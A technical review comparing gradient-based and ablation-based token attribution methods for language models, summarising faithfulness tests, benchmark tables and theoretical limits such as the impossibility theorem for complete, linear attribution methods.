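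Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. This would fit the work of Balduzzi and colleagues on untrained networks. Saturation is another possible cause.

Replacing the norm with the average of the gradient's signed entries lowered BERT's precision to between 0.38 and 0.45, because positive and negative entries cancel. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used such averages to look for single-token clues in SST2 and found them only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. Using the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm made little difference. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit didn't matter either, because with two classes the two gradients differ only by a factor that all positions share, so the ranking is the same.

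Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding. It usually did better than the gradient norm for the LSTM, but its precision for BERT was only 0.29 to 0.59. All these figures come from a single training run of each network, so they don't show how much the precision would vary between runs.

### Removing the evidence and training again

Madsen helped develop two tests of whether gradient maps are faithful. The 2021 test, Recursive ROAR, corrects a weakness of ROAR, which masks the inputs a map highlights, retrains the network and checks whether accuracy falls. When evidence is redundant, ROAR can make a faithful map look wrong. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map might highlight "great", but once that word is masked, a new network can learn to use "liked" and stay accurate. Recursive ROAR computes new maps after each round of masking and retraining.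 The new map should highlight "liked", so the next round masks that word too.

Madsen and colleagues masked another 10 per cent of the tokens in each round and plotted the network's performance against the share of tokens masked. Their faithfulness score is the area between this curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest area they considered possible. A map would score 100 if masking its top tokens immediately did as much damage as masking the whole text, and 0 if it did no better than random masking. They tested an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa on eight datasets, with five training runs each. These are the scores for the gradient norm:

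| Dataset | Task | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | Diagnosis from hospital records | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital records | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| SST | Sentiment of review sentences | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| bAbI-1 | Questions about artificial stories | 66.1 | 64.2 |
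| bAbI-2 | Questions about artificial stories | 66.3 | 57.8 |
| bAbI-3 | Questions about artificial stories | 73.0 | 34.0 |

All the RoBERTa scores are clearly above zero. For the LSTM, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for Anemia and IMDB include zero, so on those tasks the gradient norm was not reliably better than choosing words at random. In the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues trained on IMDB, the gradient norm found the single planted token every time. The two LSTMs differ in design. The evidence also differs, because without a planted token, many words in a long review suggest the reviewer's opinion.

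Integrated gradients, which averaged 50 gradients per map in this study, did better than the gradient norm on both sentiment tasks but worse on all three story tasks, for both networks. In most cases, masking the first 10 or 20 per cent of the tokens caused the largest drop in performance, which suggests that the maps ranked the most important tokens better than the rest.

Masking before retraining can also reveal the label to the new network. Suppose the maps highlight "bad" as evidence for a negative label, so the researcher masks it in negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains is then in a positive review, and the new network can learn that the word predicts a positive label. RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60 per cent masking, probably for this reason. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a map look less faithful than it is, but can never make it look more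 faithful.

### A network that is used to masks

The 2024 test avoids retraining by preparing the network for masks in advance. During training, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left half of each batch of texts intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on unmasked text. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step, recomputing the map and measuring the same network's performance at each step. They also compared the network's internal activations on these texts with those on randomly masked texts, and on most datasets found no sign that the masked inputs were unusual.

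For RoBERTa on SST2, the gradient norm scored 40.4 on the same scale, compared with 26.1 when Madsen and colleagues retrained the network. On bAbI-2 it scored 96.3, compared with 57.8. The absolute values of integrated gradients did slightly better, scoring 45.3 on SST2 and 98.3 on bAbI-2.

The improvement over Recursive ROAR does not mean that gradients are more faithful in ordinary networks. Part of the difference probably arises because the labels cannot leak in the same way without retraining. Madsen and colleagues also suggest that learning to cope with missing words may make the network's gradients more informative. The test applies only to networks trained to cope with missing words, so a developer has to plan for it before training.

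Both studies by Madsen's groups used a slightly different norm from the one Bastings and colleagues used. Madsen's groups took the gradient with respect to a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The norm of this gradient combines the embedding gradient's dot products with all the word embeddings, so it can rank tokens differently from the norm of the embedding gradient itself.

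### Ablation in generative language models

These studies of classifiers are dated, since BERT and RoBERTa came out in 2018 and 2019 and LSTMs are older still. Computing a gradient map requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers have to test newer methods on open models. Liu and colleagues tested their method on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. These are much smaller than the strongest models in use today but generate text in a similar way.

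Liu and colleagues used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage from clues spread over several sentences. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation after reading the German original. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table summarises these falls, so higher numbers are better. They call the gradient norm Semantic Scope.

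| Model | Dataset | Random choice | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | IWSLT2017 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | 0.23 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | IWSLT2017 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
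| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT2017 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT2017 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | 0.42 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3 1B | IWSLT2017 | 0.41 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Gemma-3 4B | IWSLT2017 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

Removing the tokens with the largest gradient norms did about three to six times as much damage as removing random ones. The gradient norm beat gradient times input in six of the 12 cases and integrated gradients in seven. It lost to both in all four Qwen cases and on translation with the larger Gemma model. In the LLaMA models, it led gradient times input by at most 0.04, with standard errors of about 0.01, so these two methods were practically equal there.

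Liu and colleagues report that a new method of theirs, either the Fisher Scope or the Temperature Scope, significantly beat the older methods in 10 of the 12 cases. The plain gradient norm was not the best method in any of the 12.

Beating random choice may not be hard. The words just before a prediction usually matter a lot, and zeroing the first token can disrupt an attention sink. A rule that removed only the first token and the most recent ones might therefore also do well without gradients. Comparing the maps with this rule would show how much the gradients add.

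In some cases, the choice of replacement matters more than the choice of method. Liu and colleagues repeated the test using the embedding of a padding token, which software normally uses to fill up short texts, instead of zeros. The results for LLaMA and Qwen were broadly similar. For the smaller Gemma model on LAMBADA, the gradient norm's score fell from 1.64 to 0.80 and the integrated gradients score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while random choice scored 0.63. For the larger Gemma model, integrated gradients lost its clear lead on translation, and both methods scored 0.42. Neither replacement is an ordinary word, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the model's reliance on the text.

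### Removing the same amount of text for every method

Some tests keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score in the map, and otherwise set it to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods with high average scores when the aim is to preserve the prediction. For film reviews in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for the plain gradient, which they call Saliency.

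To solve this, Huang and Chan raise every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a target. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01 into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which raises their average from about 0.33 to about 0.47. The tokens keep the same ranking by score. Huang and Chan varied the target from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how well the high-scoring tokens preserve the model's predictions on their own and how much the predictions change without them.

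The tests used a Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on sentiment, yes-or-no questions and text generation. In the test of preserving predictions, the plain gradient scored higher on average than random scores in both models (0.500 against 0.427 in one and 0.467 against 0.365 in the other). In the test of removing tokens, it did better than random scores in one model (0.878 against 0.779) and slightly worse in the other (0.490 against 0.499). Results were similar for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, where the gradient clearly beat random scores at preserving predictions (0.603 against 0.510) but barely did so at removing tokens (0.385 against 0.377).

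Most of the methods Huang and Chan tested, including the plain gradient, did better than random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. They do not know whether the models need a lot of context or the maps put the top tokens in the wrong order. The adjustment may also contribute to this result. If one token scores 1 and nine others score 0.01, reaching an average of 0.5 raises the nine to 0.44, so a token that scored 100 times higher than each of the others is now only about twice as likely to be chosen. The test therefore depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and nothing in the definition of a gradient norm makes it a good probability.

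Huang and Chan also tested the ranking of tokens alone. They either removed tokens starting from the top of the ranking, or started with none and added them in ranked order, and recorded how often the model's answer differed from the original. When they added tokens, the plain gradient restored the original answers faster than a random order in both smaller models and on all three classification datasets. For Mistral, it had the best average of all the methods. But when they removed tokens on the two sentiment datasets, it was no better than a random order, or slightly worse.

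Redundancy can explain this difference. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", "great" alone is enough to show that the review is positive, so a map that ranks it first does well when the researcher adds words. When the researcher removes "great" instead, "liked" still shows that the review is positive, so the same map does badly. Redundancy does not explain why the gradient sometimes did worse than a random order. That might be due to small errors in the ranking, or to the damage that many scattered gaps do to a sentence.

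### Telling the passage from memory

Sun and colleagues, whose framework includes the false passage about Newport County, tested whether a map shows where an answer came from. They sorted examples by whether the model gave the answer in the passage or one from memory. A useful map should rank the passage's words higher when the model used the passage. They tested integrated gradients, but not the plain gradient norm, on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Their main results consider only the five highest-scoring tokens.

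The ranks of the passage's words hardly differed between answers that came from the conflicting passage and answers that came from memory. When Sun and colleagues used the top scores to predict an answer's source, those from integrated gradients reduced the uncertainty by only about 9 per cent. Scores from masking one token at a time reduced it by about 20 per cent, though the results varied widely. With two long passages, integrated gradients tended to score the later one higher, even when the answer came from the earlier one. Sun and colleagues conclude that widely used gradient-based methods are of little value for understanding how models use context.

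Yet integrated gradients did well in their ablation tests and ranked second of four methods at locating the answer word when the model had copied it from the passage. With one conflicting passage, that word typically ranked about third. These results are compatible if "Ankara" scores high in both groups. The logit for "Newport" may depend on a competing answer in the passage even when the model answers "Newport", so a high score for "Ankara" would not show which answer the model chose. Sun and colleagues also divided each map's scores by their total, which removes any overall difference in sensitivity between the two groups.

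Their conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the studies of classifiers show that integrated gradients and the gradient norm can give very different results. It is still a reason to be cautious about the gradient norm, which has no sign and so gives even less information about whether a passage supported the answer.

### Why the same sentences produce different verdicts

Most of these studies use SST2, a collection of short review sentences. When a clue was planted in the sentences, the gradient norm found the decisive tokens in BERT at least 99 per cent of the time. On the original sentences, it scored 26 out of 100 for RoBERTa with retraining and 40 without. In Huang and Chan's removal test, it did worse than random scores in all three language models.

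The figures 0.99 and 26 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The sentences also contain different kinds of evidence. A planted token determines the label regardless of the other words, and the researcher knows which token it is. In an ordinary review, "dull", "never" and "funny" may affect the prediction together, and there may be no correct way to rank them.

The studies also use the same names for different calculations. Bastings and colleagues compute gradient times input as the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be negative, and rank positive scores highest. Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result, which is never negative. For a gradient of (3, −4) and an embedding of (4, 3), the products of the entries are 12 and −12, so the first formula gives 0 and the second gives about 17. The difference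 in formula may therefore partly explain why the method did poorly for BERT and well for newer models.

Because of these differences, a result from one network may not hold for another. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple planted clues in BERT, but their LSTM results show that this advice doesn't apply to every network. After their retraining tests, Madsen and colleagues advise researchers to measure faithfulness for each combination of model and task.

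## Do other attribution methods correct the faults of gradient magnitude?

Other attribution methods correct some faults of the gradient norm, but none corrects them all, and most add a choice that can change the scores. They also measure different things, so two methods can score the inputs to the same prediction differently without either being wrong. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* gives an example in which GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have". The gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure of single words produced three different maps, and none matched the grammar, which requires the verb to agree with the noun "report".

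| Method | What a token's score measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Largest effect of a tiny change to the embedding | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Estimated effect of shrinking the embedding to zero | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | The token's share of the difference between the output and the output for a baseline input | 20 to 1,000 backward passes |
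| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over slightly altered inputs | About 50 backward passes |
| HETA | A mixture of attention, curvature and the effect of masking the token | Extra backward passes, plus one forward pass per token |
| CAGE | Influence on a generated word, both directly and through earlier generated text | One map per generated token or sentence |
| Ablation | Effect of removing or replacing the token | One forward pass per token |

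### Gradient times input

The gradient norm ignores the size of the input. In $y = 10a + b$, it ranks $a$ above $b$ even if $a$ is only 0.01 and $b$ is 1. Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$g_t \cdot x_t \approx F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

This gives $a$ a score of 0.1 and $b$ a score of 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) had already used the size of this dot product to score words and rank a document's sentences.

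The dot product of a token's gradient and embedding has a sign, so unlike the gradient's norm, it can distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. But a token with gradient (3, −4) and embedding (4, 3) scores zero, because the two vectors are at right angles. To first order, shrinking this embedding to zero leaves the output unchanged, while a step of the same length in the gradient's direction raises it by 25. A zero score therefore does not mean that the output is insensitive to the token.

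The method also depends on what zero stands for. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if software stores black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The method does not solve saturation either. In the recurrent network $h_t = \tanh(5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with a first input of 1 and zeros after it, the gradient of $h_3$ with respect to the first input is 0.000004, and multiplying it by the input, 1, does not change it.

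### Integrated gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline stands for the absence of information. For each input number $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

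Adding up the results for the numbers in a token's embedding gives that token's score. The scores of all the tokens sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

With a baseline of zeros, the line for the recurrent network passes through the steep region near $x_1 = 0$. The first input gets a score of 0.9999, which is the whole change in $h_3$, and the later inputs get zero because they equal their baselines.

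A computer approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring this sum within 5 per cent of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation model. The recurrent example shows why some networks need so many. With 20 points, their formula gives the first input a score of only 0.39, because the first point is at 0.05, where $h_3$ has already risen to 0.84. With 300 points, the score is 0.96. Completeness is a useful check here, since a total of 0.39 is clearly too low.

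The score also depends on the baseline. The first input's score is 2 with a baseline of −1 and about 0.00002 with a baseline of 0.5. All of these scores are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline.

Integrated gradients also handle the redundant inputs in $y = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$. With a baseline of zeros and an input of $a = b = 1$, they give each input 0.5, although both gradients are zero there. Other methods can divide the credit differently. For example, take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all possible orders, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

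Text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of zeros, though they acknowledge that these do not correspond to any valid text. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. With this baseline, they found a suspicious trigger in a model that classified questions. The name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

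The points between the baseline and the text are not valid inputs either, but they can decide how the tokens share the credit. Suppose that two tokens can each have only the value 0 or 1, and compare these networks:

$$F_1 = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{a+b}{2} + 3a(1-a)b$$

The extra term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so the networks agree on all four possible inputs. But for the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give the tokens 0.5 each in $F_1$, and 0 and 1 in $F_2$. Completeness fixes the total attribution, but its division between the tokens can depend on how the network behaves at inputs that no real text produces.

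DeepLIFT avoids the long sum by comparing each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passing the differences back in a single backward pass (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). In the recurrent example, with a reference of zeros, it also gives the first input 0.9999. Its weakness, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the chain rule does not hold for such finite differences in general. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can therefore get different DeepLIFT scores, which cannot happen with gradients or integrated gradients.

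### What happens when the inputs shift

Multiplying by the input introduces another problem. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first received pixels from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and constants in its first layer cancelled the shift. Both networks had the same weights and made the same predictions.

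The two networks had identical plain gradient maps but different maps for gradient times input. Integrated gradients gave them identical maps with a black image as the baseline but different maps with a baseline of zeros, which makes sense because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues instead shifted the images by a pattern of checkered boxes, the networks' integrated gradients maps differed with every baseline they tried, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

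A researcher who knows about the shift can apply it to the baseline too. The difference $x - x'$ then stays the same, and so do the integrated gradients. This is harder with language models, because nobody can tell by looking which embedding corresponds to a black image. Suppose software adds (1, 0) to every embedding and the model subtracts it before the first layer. The token with gradient (3, −4) and embedding (4, 3) now has the embedding (5, 3), so the dot product of its gradient and embedding rises from 0 to 3, while its gradient norm is still 5.

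Gradient norms have the opposite weakness, because they change with the units of the embeddings and gradient times input does not.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad addresses gradients that jump around between nearly identical inputs. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and found that the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. They therefore add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

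$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

For an image classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values usually gave the best-looking maps. Using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

In $y = 0.01\sin(1000a) + b$, the gradient for $a$ is 10 at $a = 0$, although $a$ hardly affects the output. If we add noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the inputs, the exact average gradient for $a$ is practically zero, while the gradient for $b$ stays at 1. But an average over only fifty noisy copies has a chance error of about 1 in the gradient for $a$, which is as large as the gradient for $b$. This is because the individual gradients for $a$ are typically about 7 in size, and averaging divides the error by the square root of 50.

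A researcher working with text also has to decide whether to average the gradients before or after taking their length. In this example, averaging the absolute values removes most of the benefit, because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel and $a$ gets about 6.4.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images, and found them more coherent than maps from plain gradients or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the network. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision.

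SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large. In the recurrent network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would almost never move the first input from 1 to the steep region near zero. SmoothGrad's behaviour also depends on the method it averages. In tests by Kindermans and colleagues, it was stable under the constant shift with plain gradients, but not with gradient times input.

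### Why scores that add up can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values. Both are complete, meaning that the scores $\phi_j$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline, which may be one input or a whole collection. Both are also linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

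The theorem concerns how the output changes when one input moves within a small interval around its current value. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside that interval, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet the second condition if they are large enough.

Suppose someone wants to tell from the score alone whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of recognising a rising model as rising, and $q$ the lowest probability of recognising a falling model as falling. For any complete and linear method,

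$$p + q \le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss also gives a total of 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as flat and steep.

The reason is easy to see with a single input, where completeness requires the score to be $f(x) - f(x')$. One model rises steadily from 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls steadily to 1 at $x = 1$. Both have a score of 1, but their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1. The general proof constructs a model for any combination of score and local behaviour. The gradient norm is 1 for both models here, so it would not distinguish them either, but it would distinguish them from a model that is flat around $x = 1$.

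The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects local sensitivity if the changes to the input are small enough. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but they cannot reveal local behaviour for every model in the class. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe the result when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

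Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. The experiments included no text, and they tested changes of up to 10 per cent of an input's range, while integrated gradients describe the difference from a baseline that may be far away.

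### Second derivatives and masking

HETA, short for Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, combines three measurements. Pramanik and colleagues designed it for language models that generate text from left to right, and define a token's score as

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the prediction, accounting for both the attention weights and the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ estimates curvature from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. In the experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5.

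Curvature can reveal an effect at a point where the slope is zero, but not in a region that is flat throughout. In the recurrent example, the second derivative of $h_3$ with respect to the first input is only about −0.00002. Masking that input would change $h_3$ from 0.9999 to 0, so HETA handles this fault through its masking term. The term removes one token at a time, so it can miss redundant tokens. Because $M_i$ multiplies the rest of the score, a token with little measured attention gets a low score even if masking it has a large effect.

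Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on models with up to 70 billion weights. HETA beat all nine rival methods on two measures of how predictions respond when tokens are weakened according to their scores. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it scored 10.3 on one of these measures in a test of long-range word associations, while the best rival scored 2.05. Removing any of HETA's three parts made the results worse. The main comparison includes integrated gradients but not the plain gradient norm. Huang and Chan also criticise measures of this kind because they depend on a method's average score as well as its ranking.

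Another test placed a story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question. Its measure is the total score of the highlighted tokens in the science passage minus the total score of those in the story. Since all the scores add up to 1, the result cannot exceed 1, yet Pramanik and colleagues report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. It is therefore hard to say what HETA's lead on this test means.

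HETA needs more time and memory than a gradient map. Computing the full Hessian is impractical, so Pramanik and colleagues approximate it within windows of 512 tokens. For the largest model, they compute second-order terms only in the last six layers.

### Following influence through generated text

None of these methods tracks influence that passes through generated words, such as the possible route from "teacher" through the masculine noun "leraar" to "zijn" ("his") in the Dutch translation by Sarti and colleagues. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, which adds influence along such routes to the scores of an existing method.

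CAGE first uses that method to score every earlier token, in the prompt or in the generated text, for each new token. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they become shares. If the matrix $A$ contains these shares, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers routes through one generated token, $A^3$ covers routes through two, and so on. Suppose "leraar" takes 0.8 of its influence from "teacher" and 0.2 from "her", while "zijn" takes 0.1 from "teacher", 0.3 from "her" and 0.6 from "leraar". The total influence of "teacher" on "zijn" is then $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$. For "her" it is 0.42, although "her" had the larger direct share.

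This calculation assumes that each word passes on influence in proportion to the influence it received, which can be wrong. For example, "teacher" may have determined the profession that "leraar" names, while the model used the masculine form by default. If only the masculine form affected "zijn", CAGE would still credit "teacher" for the pronoun. Setting negative scores to zero also discards evidence against a word. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's internal computation.

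CAGE was tested with five existing methods, including integrated gradients but not the plain gradient norm, on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The tests scored sentences instead of tokens to save computation. When the highest-scoring sentences were removed from the prompt, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 80 main comparisons. The average improvement was 11 per cent on long questions and lists of facts, and 16 per cent on mathematics problems.

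The abstract reports average faithfulness gains of up to 40 per cent, but that figure comes from a different test, which measured how evenly the scores covered the relevant sentences of a mathematics problem. CAGE did better in 17 of that test's 20 comparisons. The test assumes that a model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness. It was also fairly easy, because each distractor was the words "Unrelated sentence."

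### Removing inputs and replacing internal states

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it repeatedly to find out. This is reliable but can take many runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting, without false alarms, whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in any of ten inputs, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

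Ablation is a cheaper version of the same idea. It measures reliance directly, as

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ without token } t)$$

and needs no assumption about slopes. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes, which can run in parallel. But removing tokens one at a time misses redundancy, and the same text has 499,500 pairs of tokens and far more larger groups, so a researcher usually has to guess which tokens might replace each other. Removing whole sentences or every mention of a name is often a sensible start.

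The effect also depends on the replacement. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single one by averaging over all the tokens that could occupy the position. Their score for token $t$ in a prompt $p$ that produced the response $r$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)\;P(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at } t)}$$

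The weights $P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)$ come from the language model itself, so likely replacements count most. Suppose that only "dog", "baby" and "child" could fill a gap, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.6 after "dog" and 0.01 after either of the others. The denominator is 0.128, and "dog" scores $\log(0.6/0.128)$, or about 1.5. Calculating the score exactly requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary, and this still changes only one position at a time.

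All of these scores measure an effect on an output, so they cannot detect stored information that does not yet affect that output, such as a token held in an LSTM's cell while the output gate is closed.

A more direct test of memory is to replace the network's internal state. The researcher runs the network on two texts that differ only in an early token, copies the state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. In the recurrent example, a first input of 1 gives $h_2 = 0.999$ and a first input of −1 gives $h_2 = -0.999$. Copying the second value into the first run changes $h_3$ from 0.9999 to −0.9999. The later inputs are the same in both runs, so the state must have carried the difference. For the LSTM, the researcher would replace the cell's content while the gate is shut and check the outputs after the gate opens.

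In a similar intervention, Airlangga and colleagues erased selected channels of a Mamba model, and its recall of the first statement dropped. Such experiments need a new run for each replacement and can miss redundant copies of the information. In a transformer, a researcher may have to replace keys and values at many positions and in several layers. Replacing only part of a state can create a combination that the network would never produce, so a large effect may partly reflect the disruption.
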